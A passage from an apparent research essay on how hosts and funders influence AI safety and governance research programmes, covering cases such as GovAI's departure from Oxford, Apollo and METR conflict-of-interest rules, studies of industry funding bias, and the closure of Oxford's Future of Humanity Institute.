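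The host might have a reason to interfere even if it had no view on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a recommended grant of $2,916,898 for the institute's salaries and other running costs. Open Philanthropy has also commissioned global health research from Rethink Priorities. If an IAPS paper angered Open Philanthropy, researchers in other departments who had nothing to do with the paper could lose funding. A shared funder can therefore threaten a hosted programme's independence, although it may never do so.

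IAPS was still legally part of Rethink Priorities in 2025, when Rethink Priorities received the institute's grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Late that year, Rethink Priorities was preparing to spin IAPS out. It explained that both sides expected to achieve more apart, partly because IAPS needed a different kind of operational support, and did not mention intellectual freedom. The institute's governance page still describes the sponsorship but is undated, so the recipient named on its next large grant will be better evidence of whether the move is complete.

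### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

In the cases so far, the host was a possible threat to independence, but GovAI's host guarded against a conflict of interest.

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI traces its origins to one group started at Yale in 2016 and another at Oxford in 2017. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI company. According to GovAI, the university replied that he could not hold both posts, and that GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre unless he did. GovAI decided to leave Oxford and become a nonprofit.

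GovAI's announcement gives no reason for Oxford's refusal. Oxford may have been applying an ordinary rule about outside employment, not judging AI companies. The centre had other reasons to leave. It had already considered setting up a nonprofit, mainly to reduce its administrative burden, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Oxford's operational control still affected the move, because five people from the Future of Humanity Institute who were likely to play prominent parts in the new organisation needed the university's approval first.

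The announcement named Dafoe as a co-leader of the new GovAI, and a commenter objected. Dafoe's employer, DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet, and regulation of AI companies can affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included the question of what legal and other tools a state could use to "exert control over AI companies", and the commenter asked how a co-leader employed by DeepMind would influence that work. The commenter later withdrew a claim that Alphabet is obliged to maximise its share price, but the objection does not depend on it, because salary, loyalty and career prospects give an employee reasons to avoid damaging an employer.

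GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It had not yet settled its rules on conflicts, but it expected to have a board on which none of industry, policy and academia held a majority. Anyone with a clear conflict over a job candidate or a piece of research, such as a ranking of how responsibly AI companies behave, would withdraw from the decision. GovAI took no money from private companies at the time, and it promised to refuse donations that it believed might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. The commenter welcomed this but wanted a permanent ban on company money, because even the hope of a future grant can influence research.

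Recusal works reasonably well for a ranking, since someone has to approve it and a person with a conflict can stay out of that decision. GovAI researchers designed something close to a ranking in 2024, a rubric for grading AI companies' safety frameworks. But recusal does little about questions that nobody raises. If junior researchers avoid proposing a study because it might embarrass a senior colleague's employer, the colleague has no decision to withdraw from. A balanced board is similarly limited, because it can stop industry members from outvoting the others, but one respected founder's influence may matter more than the votes.

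By the time of the relaunch, Dafoe's role was smaller than first announced. GovAI named Ben Garfinkel acting director. Dafoe became president and one of five advisory board members, while leading DeepMind's team for long-term AI strategy and governance.

When GovAI became what its website calls an independent nonprofit, in 2021, it was independent only of Oxford. It moved to a fiscal sponsor, at first the Centre for Effective Altruism and later Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* policy from this period placed the group under the authority of Effective Ventures' trustees. Its own advisory board, now chaired by Dafoe, could only make recommendations, although GovAI promised to follow them. The policy asked people with moderate or strong conflicts to withdraw from a decision, and those with strong conflicts also not to give opinions on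 it.

So for about three years a second host, Effective Ventures, had final authority over GovAI. Its trustees could have overruled the advisory board, whose chair worked at DeepMind. They therefore had the power to limit the conflict of interest that Oxford had refused to allow, whether or not they used it.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that the sponsorship ended in 2024. GovAI set up a US charity with a UK subsidiary, and its advisory board became a board of directors with legal authority. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra, another of the original advisers, left at that point. The report gives no reason, but Dafoe may have left partly because a seat with legal authority would have made his conflict of interest more serious. In November 2026 the board had four members, none of them listed as an employee of an AI company. Dafoe was still an affiliate, as were three other Google DeepMind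 employees.

Financial independence has come more slowly. In its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for the next two years, a period that included its move out of Effective Ventures. It also planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024 to attract a wider range of donors, but a year later it was planning to make that hire in 2025. So during the spin-out, the new board had full legal authority over GovAI, but one funder could have put the organisation in serious difficulty.

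A group that leaves its host becomes legally independent only if it does not join another, and GovAI was not legally independent until 2024. Leaving can also remove a restraint, because a host that can forbid studies can forbid second jobs too. After 2021, Oxford could no longer make Dafoe choose between GovAI and DeepMind. Staying at Oxford would not have guaranteed better research on regulation, and the group might have lost its founder. But once the university's rule no longer applied, GovAI had to write and enforce its own rule on second jobs.

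### Conflict rules and who pays

A group can adopt such rules before it leaves its host. Apollo Research published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* in November 2025. According to its *Updates*, it announced less than two months later that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor.

Apollo refuses work if its pay depends on the outcome. It accepts payment for evaluations, but no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation, and Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its results. A hosted programme could adopt these rules without its own board or registration, but its host would need to honour them too. If the host took a donation from an AI company, it could create a conflict of interest that the programme had avoided.

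Apollo and METR disagree about whether an evaluator should take a company's money. Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, following the practice of older industries with established evaluators. METR refuses payment and has also become stricter about individual donors. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI companies if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

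Apollo's approach makes it less reliant on philanthropists, and the rule against outcome-based pay removes the crudest incentive to please a client. But Apollo still has a reason to please clients, because a company that receives a harsh evaluation can pay in full and hire someone else next time. To judge how much this matters, an outsider would need to know what share of Apollo's income comes from its largest client. METR has no contracts of this kind to lose, but it can lose its access, so both groups depend on the companies.

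That dependence may grow. In September 2026 Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They would see far more than they do now but would need the company's cooperation every day. The company would become something like a second host, controlling the evaluators' access but not their employment.

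## How a host can shape the research agenda

A host shapes a programme's research agenda whenever it influences, intentionally or not, which questions the programme studies, how it studies them or what it publishes. The clearest case is an order to drop a study, but orders cause arguments and leave a record, so a sensible host will rarely give one. Over several years, routine decisions about whom to admit, hire and promote probably change more research than orders do.

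### Seven routes of influence

Direct instruction is the only route that always requires intent. The host tells a programme to start, change or abandon a piece of work, and the staff of a Model A programme have to comply. The host can also tell staff not to collect certain evidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes allegations by four Meta employees that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual reality devices. The employees also alleged that Meta deleted evidence of harm, and Meta answered that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. A nonprofit host's lawyers could give similar advice out of ordinary caution, which would leave no findings for anyone to leak later.

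A host usually controls public statements for another reason. It wants to protect its reputation and its other projects, so it asks to see papers, blog posts or press statements in advance. Effective Ventures' communications policy is one example. If some findings get through more easily than others, the published research can be misleading as a whole even when every paper is accurate. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors, for example, know of no study published by Facebook on a measure against hate speech that failed, although the company has presumably tried several.

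A host also approves grants and donors, which US hosts must do to keep discretion and control over the money. It may refuse a grant for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a funder paying too little towards overheads or wanting reports that the finance team cannot produce. If nobody else is funding the topic, the programme still has to drop it.

Hiring and promotion rules can also shape the agenda without anyone intending it. A university may insist on a doctorate and pay on a fixed scale, which makes it hard to recruit the software engineers who build tests of AI models. The programme then drifts towards questions that philosophers and economists can answer without building software. If promotion depends on journal articles, junior researchers have a good reason to avoid a two-year software project that will produce none. A hiring freeze, such as the one at Oxford that affected the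 Future of Humanity Institute, can narrow the agenda further, because a programme that cannot replace people who leave may have to drop the subjects they worked on.

How the host judges work affects what researchers propose as well as their careers. *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* quotes researchers who felt they had to prove in advance that a project would succeed. One said that applicants practically need to have half the work done before they get the money. Under that standard, the safest proposal extends something the team has already tried, which puts new or distant questions at a disadvantage. A host that asks for evidence of policy influence every few months would similarly push teams towards questions governments are already asking.

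A host can shape the research agenda before a programme arrives, by choosing which programmes to accept. Rethink Priorities, for example, has taken on only a small share of the groups that expressed interest. Even if it never influenced the research of the projects it accepted, its choices affected which research got done, at least where the other groups found no support elsewhere.

Finally, researchers may anticipate what the host will dislike and never propose it. *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* documents this habit among grant applicants, with 18 comments in which researchers from various countries and disciplines described tailoring topics, designs and methods to what would probably win funding. The number of comments does not show how common the habit is, and some of the tailoring is superficial, since researchers may also write a large proposal for the income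 and spend a small part of the money on the work they care about. This can happen without the host doing anything or knowing about it. Researchers can also guess wrong and spend years avoiding a subject the host would have welcomed.

### How selection can bias a whole field

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that a funder can push a field towards a false conclusion without changing any researcher's mind. Its main case is a class of drugs that doctors prescribed for irregular heartbeats in the hope of preventing heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard suspected that the drugs could be dangerous and judged them by whether patients died, which takes years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks.

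Drug companies funded the quick method. Researchers who used it published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and it became the default even among scientists who took no company money. When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Yet Morganroth's views were the same before any company hired him. A randomised trial reported in 1989 showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

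The money may still have influenced these researchers unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which that cannot happen. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments. The better one succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the worse one 45 per cent, but each researcher uses a slightly different method, which makes a treatment look better or worse than it is. They all revise their beliefs honestly in response to their own results and their neighbours'.

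A company then funds anyone whose method makes the worse treatment look more than three percentage points better than it really is. The funding does nothing except let that person run more trials. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. If E is the number of trials a researcher runs in each round, the newcomer copies researcher k with probability

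E(k) ÷ (the sum of E over all the remaining researchers).

In the simulation, a researcher who runs 150 trials a round is twice as likely to pass their method on as one who runs 75. Even a small amount of funding made the field significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts made it less likely still. The company had no effect when everyone started with the same method, because it had no different methods to choose between.

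Getting a host, much like getting a grant, lets a research group hire, publish more and train newcomers, who tend to learn its methods. A host that consistently prefers one kind of work, such as work that yields a paper within a year, can therefore shape the research agenda even if it has no commercial interest. Hosts may have different preferences, however, and their choices would then partly cancel out, unlike those of drug companies that all fund research in the hope of the same result. The danger is greatest when a few like-minded hosts house most of a field's new groups.

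### What studies of research funding show

Most of the evidence on who sets research agendas concerns companies that pay for research. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises a 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, who found 36 relevant articles. In 19 of them, researchers found that industry tends to favour questions about products and activities it can sell. Another seven drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These seven are the best evidence of intent, because they describe strategies for reshaping whole fields, including research agendas meant to protect companies from lawsuits. In the remaining ten, researchers described their own experience, and industry funding tended to accompany a shift towards applied work.

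The food industry gives an idea of the size of the effect. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study by Fabbri and colleagues in which 40 per cent of food companies' research projects dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 per cent with highly processed food. The research on exercise may be sound. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to Mars had published enough detail for the analysis, so the figures may not hold for the whole industry.

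*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review of 75 papers on drug and device studies, covers results rather than agendas. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. Sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of method and were better at blinding (keeping participants or researchers unaware of who receives which treatment).

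So careless methods do not explain the difference, but the choice of question might explain some of it. A 2006 overview of clinical trials, which *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also cites, found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be honest and well run without testing whether a competitor's drug is better.

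The pattern seems to persist in newer trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80 per cent). Both groups had some company money, so this comparison cannot show how trials without any would have turned out.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a non-commercial funder, sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning the money differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH wanted. Both effects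 faded after four to five years.

Myers then estimated how much money it would take for a scientist to change direction. He used the money on offer in each competition, how far a scientist's earlier work was from the subject, and whether the scientist applied. A scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, far more than the NIH's common grants provide. However, he adds in the abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

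These results count against the idea that researchers simply follow money. If persuading scientists to change subject costs so much, a funder that wants more work on a subject would do better to find people who already study it, which makes selection the more plausible route. But Myers studied established biomedical scientists who were free to turn down a new subject, whereas a host can close a subject to its own employees without paying them to switch. Young AI safety researchers have also had less time to specialise, so they are probably cheaper to move.

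### Company money in AI and social media research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, the best-known study of company money in AI research, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52 per cent) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. They found too little information to classify another 118. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 per cent), but that group is too small for the difference to mean much. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies' behaviour with the tobacco industry's, but say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence universities. The figures also do not measure whether the money affected the recipients' research.

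Counting papers instead of people gives a much lower figure. For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They found that 11 per cent acknowledged industry funding in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022, the last year they covered. *The Grey Hoodie Project* counts a professor who once won a company award as funded for an entire career, whereas this study counted only papers that acknowledged company money. Acknowledgements miss some funding, so the true share of papers is likely to be higher.

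The closest evidence on choice of topics comes from *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from a company that owns a social media platform, but only 20 per cent of all the papers gave any sign of such a tie. The team sorted the papers into five topics. If the companies had no influence on topics, about half the papers in each should have had ties. This was true of three topics, but ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation and rarer in research on platform dynamics.

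This pattern is consistent with companies steering attention from their products to their users. However, the team could not tell whether the companies had changed researchers' priorities or had supported people whose priorities already suited them. The top 10 per cent of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company support, which shows that the companies were selective but not which explanation is correct.

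The results for AI safety are less clear. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems after release, such as persuasion, misinformation or use in medicine, compared with 6 per cent of university papers. Since universities share this gap, company ownership is unlikely to be the main reason for it. Both the companies and the universities may find such problems less interesting, and university researchers usually lack the data, which the companies hold.

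*Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites several studies in which commercialisation had not significantly skewed academic agendas. It also notes that surveys and interviews can miss an influence that researchers do not notice themselves. This weakness affects the evidence both for and against such skewing.

### Why the evidence applies only partly to hosts

These studies concern funders, and a host may contribute no money. A fiscal sponsor normally has no product that bad results could damage, so the findings about drug and food companies probably overstate what to expect from a charity or a university. The NIH is a better comparison, because it had preferences about subjects but no product to protect.

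The studies may understate a host's influence in one respect. A Model A host can dismiss researchers and decide who fills the next post, whereas a company that dislikes a professor's findings can end a grant but has neither power. The evidence indicates that selection and anticipation occur and that neither requires bad faith, but it provides no figure for how far a typical host changes a programme's research.

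### Does hosting distort an agenda?

A critic of hosting could argue as follows:

1. A host has interests and preferences of its own, and they differ from the programme's.
2. The host controls money, posts or approvals that the programme needs.
3. Its decisions therefore favour some research over other research, and researchers adjust to them.
4. So the programme's agenda differs from the one it would have had on its own.
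5. The difference makes the research worse.

Most hosts have some preferences, since even one indifferent to the research wants to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. But a sponsor that mainly keeps accounts for unrelated projects may have no opinion on most research questions, in which case its preferences affect only the few studies that could embarrass it. A sponsor also has much less control over a Model C grantee. The claim that researchers adjust fits the interviews with grant applicants, but Myers's estimate suggests that they do not adjust far, at least when they are established and free to refuse.

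This makes it likely that hosting changes an agenda somewhat. Showing that the change is for the worse would require a separate argument that the programme would have chosen better alone.

Senior researchers at a host nonprofit can tell a new team that its experiment will not answer its question, which may lead the team to drop a bad study. But unfamiliar work can look weak for a while. A careful cardiologist who spent years waiting for survival data, for example, would have seemed unproductive beside colleagues who published every few months. A host can avoid most of this problem by offering advice that the team is free to ignore, rather than holding a veto over its studies.

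A host may also protect unpopular work from pressure by funders. If a funder complains about a paper, a large host with many sources of income can ignore the complaint, but a group of five with one grant may not be able to. Even so, if the funder leaves, the host cannot fill the gap with funds restricted to other projects, and a host that depends on the same funder has its own reason to give way.

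A host also lends credibility. A finding that irritates a government or a company is harder to dismiss when it comes from a well-known university. Companies have long understood this, and part of the value of funding academics, according to Bak-Coleman et al. (2025), is that the results look more legitimate than internal research. A host's name makes people more likely to listen, but it is not evidence that the work is right.

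The strongest objection to the argument is that a group that leaves its host is still subject to outside preferences, because it needs funders, who also select projects and have their own idea of good work. Funding from a source with no stake in the results doesn't automatically correct a bias either. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model and found that this funder made the bias worse if it simply rewarded the most productive researchers, because company money had already made some of them productive.

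Most hosted programmes depend on funders as well as on the host, so leaving the host removes one source of influence without necessarily strengthening the funders' influence. Hosting compares well with independence mainly when it gives a group a wider choice of funders, for example foundations that fund only registered charities. Critics are right that hosting affects what people study, but they have not shown that independent groups study better things. Their claim that hosts distort research is most convincing when the host stands to gain or lose from the results.

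### Terms that protect an agenda

A hosting agreement can reduce each kind of influence, although none of the terms removes the host's legal control.

| Route | Can it happen without intent? | Protective term | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | No | Written research remit | Stop a study, if it is willing to depart openly from the remit |
| Selection of programmes | Yes | Outside advisory board that comments on admissions | Turn away any applicant |
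| Hiring and promotion rules | Yes | Delegated hiring | Apply its employment rules and freeze posts |
| Approval of grants and donors | Yes | Dispute resolution with a deadline | Refuse the money |
| Measure of good work | Yes | Outside advisory board that reviews the research | Ignore the board's advice |
| Control of public statements | Yes | Publication without approval | Block unlawful or confidential material |
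| Researchers' anticipation | Yes | Right to leave | Stop work in the meantime |

A written research remit is most useful when it is specific. If the remit is only "research on AI safety", the host could move a team from testing models to writing policy briefs without breaking its promise. A remit to test whether AI models deceive their users, "including models made by the host's donors", would prevent that. The remit cannot bind English trustees to continue a study that they sincerely think is harmful, but it can require them to give written reasons for stopping. Few boards will want to record that they stopped a study because it annoyed a donor.

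The right to publish without approval needs an exception, because the host may have to pay if a paper defames someone or reveals a secret. The agreement could give the host a week to raise legal or security objections but bar it from objecting to the paper's conclusions. Without a deadline, the host could hold up a paper by never finishing its review.

Delegated hiring lets the programme's director set the criteria and choose candidates, while the host checks visas, pay and compliance with employment law. Delegation does little to protect the programme from a general hiring freeze, because a host in financial trouble will not exempt one team for long. An agreement can at least bar the host from freezing posts already funded by a restricted grant, unless it has a legal reason to do so.

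An outside advisory board helps most when the host has a poor way of measuring good work. A philosophy faculty may be unable to judge a software tool for testing AI models, but three engineers from other institutions can. Their opinion would also help a junior researcher whose work does not fit the host's promotion criteria. The host can disregard the board's advice, as Effective Ventures' trustees could have done with advice from GovAI's board, but this would be more awkward if the board had the right to publish it.

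Disputes about grants are harder for an outsider to settle. A mediator can establish whether the host refused a donor because of the paperwork or because of the topic, and can push for a decision before the offer expires. But a US host that let the mediator make the final decision could lose the control that tax law requires. The agreement should therefore require time-limited mediation and leave the final decision to the host.

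The right to leave supports all the other terms. Researchers who know their programme can move to another charity have less reason to avoid subjects the host might dislike, and the host knows it could lose the fee and the team if it interferes. In Model A, the steering committee has to hold this right. The right is worth little if no other charity would take the project or if the work cannot survive a gap of several months.

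How well such terms work is uncertain. Even in biomedicine, where funding bias is well documented, Barbour, Rousseau and colleagues write that identifying the policies most likely to reduce it will take a coordinated research effort. Disclosure alone looks weak. In the 2026 study of social media research, 42 per cent of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests had ties that should have been disclosed under the journals' rules. A programme that publishes its whole hosting agreement gives readers more to check than one that only names its host.

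### When the host is an AI developer

An AI developer is the hardest case because it sells the systems that the programme would study. Bad results could delay a product or invite regulation, so the developer has the commercial motive that a charity normally lacks. As an employer it would control hiring, promotion and publication, and the researchers would need its permission to use its unreleased models. Such control can affect the tone of research. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Google told its scientists in documents that were later leaked to "strike a positive tone", and papers on certain topics had to go through its policy and public relations staff.

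The protective terms are also weaker here. A right to publish without approval conflicts with protecting trade secrets, some of which, such as a method for disabling a model's safeguards, would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Strauss and colleagues note that companies typically require approval of publications even when they partner with universities. A right to leave protects researchers less when they cannot take the models with them.

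A recent dispute at OpenAI offers an analogy, though it involved ordinary employees rather than a hosted programme. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

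Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the company has not published the details of its investigation. They would have the same difficulty judging any serious dispute in a programme hosted by a developer. The developer would write the confidentiality rules, investigate alleged breaches and decide on dismissals, and it could truthfully say that much of the evidence was too sensitive to release.

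The most practical protection is to separate employment from access. An outside nonprofit or university employs the researchers and guarantees their salaries, and the developer only gives them access to its models and data under a written agreement. The developer can then end their access but not their jobs, and it cannot promote the people whose findings it prefers. It could still grant access only to researchers it expects to be friendly, but this would be harder if the agreement let the outside employer choose the staff, subject to security checks.

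## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the danger that new technologies could destroy them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and the university closed it in April 2024. FHI's conflict with the university is the best-documented one between a hosted group and its host in AI safety, but nearly all the evidence comes from FHI's side.

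*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, is the longest insider account. Anders Sandberg, who worked there as a researcher from January 2006 until it closed, warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine article by the journalist Tom Ough, draws on interviews with Bostrom and former staff and includes more criticism of FHI than Sandberg's report. However, Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with only a general statement, and his magazine is funded by Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's largest donor.

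### From three years to nineteen

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in its history. Bostrom, who had come to the Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow, heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift paid for FHI. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which extended its first grant until 2012 and then funded a second programme. Sandberg gives these figures for the main sources of money:

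| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Starting the institute, with extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Risks in the insurance industry |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million | Various donations |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
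| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million | Expansion, without restrictions on topic |

The 2018 grant was more than twice as large as all the others in the table combined. FHI grew from a director and three salaried researchers to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. By then, according to Ough, it was larger than the faculty that housed it and had far more non-philosophers than philosophers. But the university still employed all its staff, and FHI still depended on the faculty's small administrative office for new posts and grants.

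### What the university gave FHI

Bostrom's position at Oxford allowed him to ask for Martin's money. The Oxford Martin School then introduced FHI's researchers to people in other departments and supported their work with policymakers abroad. FHI also shared offices for many years with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford group, which helped FHI get started.

Oxford was also a good place to recruit. From 2018, FHI paid scholarships to doctoral students whose work was close to its own, in departments as different as law, computer science and zoology.

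Oxford's name probably mattered most while FHI's subjects were obscure. Sandberg recalls that people once derided many of them. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom complained of Oxford's endless meetings and rules but credited its inefficiency with leaving "spaces and hiding places" for unusual work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, suggested that FHI borrowed prestige from Oxford and in the longer run returned more than it had borrowed. He was commenting on Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a forum post announcing Sandberg's report.

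Some evidence suggests that FHI brought Oxford prestige in return for hosting it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, he briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, and the British prime minister quoted his colleague Toby Ord in a speech at the UN in 2021. However, some commenters doubted that Oxford had gained much prestige, and a philosophy faculty would not necessarily count a bestseller or a prime minister's speech as a success.

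### How administration limited the research

Neither Sandberg nor Ough describes Oxford ordering FHI to take up or drop a subject. Researchers had no teaching duties, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals.

The direct demands about what FHI researched came from funders. FHI's first major project, on the ethics of improving human mental abilities, had to produce agreed outputs for the European Union. Amlin's funding required FHI to do insurance research. Insurers rely on the same few computer models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether a flaw in those models could endanger the whole industry. The team produced a scoring system for this risk in 2015. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later passed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

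Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money allowed FHI to choose its own subjects, but FHI still could not hire the people it wanted. In the early years, faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and candidates had to show that they could produce work those members would understand. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. It was also very hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic career, which in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million grant, partly because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring.

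Even small grants took a lot of work to process. Carrick Flynn, who worked at FHI, once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, that is about two working days. FHI's administrators began to use "the Oxford" as a joke unit of effort, equal to reading and writing 308 emails.

The clearest case of lost research dates from the first year of the pandemic. Jan Kulveit had led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world that could warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. The expansion never happened,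 although the published accounts record no objection at Oxford to the forecasts themselves.

In late 2020 FHI's staff were shocked to learn that they could no longer hire. They could not raise money either. *Future of Humanity Institute*, the closing statement on the group's website, attributes both freezes to the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty later allowed occasional exceptions to the hiring freeze, but FHI had to negotiate each one.

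FHI's staffing policy made the freeze far more damaging. Because dismissing people at Oxford is difficult, FHI hired researchers on contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. If 40 people have three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about 13 contracts end each year. If four of those people stay, the group needs nine recruits a year to keep its size. A host that stops hiring can therefore shrink such a group quickly without dismissing anyone. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg admits that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017.

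The freeze probably affected the choice of subjects as well as the amount of research. Sandberg mentions two newer programmes from FHI's last years, one on the moral status of digital minds and one on the physical limits of what future civilisations could achieve. Both suit a small group doing theoretical work, whereas the forecasting project needed programmers and money that FHI could spend quickly. This is an inference from a few projects, and FHI had always favoured theory. But if it is right, decisions about contracts, posts and payments narrowed FHI's agenda without anyone at Oxford judging the research.

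### Two explanations for the breakdown

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the university had designed the freezes and other restrictions to throttle FHI. Several said that relations worsened after a new faculty chair, who chose not to comment, arrived in 2018. Bostrom described the new rules of 2019 and 2020 as a way "to throw sand into the gears". "FHI died because Oxford killed it," Flynn wrote in the discussion under Pablo's post.

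Staff also described a disagreement over what counts as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Bostrom thought the two also hired differently. A philosophy faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, hires another. FHI wanted to hire quickly and change subjects when something more important came up. If this is right, the faculty could have restricted FHI without being hostile to it, because it saw a group that produced a lot of paperwork and not much philosophy.

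Other former staff put more of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh dealt with the faculty for four years as FHI's administrator and later helped found a similar centre at Cambridge. He wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and he thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the largest single cause of the closure. Most of the offences were petty. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

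Ó hÉigeartaigh also believes that he partly repaired relations with the faculty and the Oxford Martin School during his time there, at least temporarily, which suggests that the relationship improved when somebody worked on it. But he was describing FHI's earlier years, so his account is better evidence of how the trouble began than of how it ended.

Cotton-Barratt made a similar criticism from inside FHI when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Somebody else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but had "set us back administratively by about a year". At some point FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to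 give it more autonomy, and staff said this went down badly.

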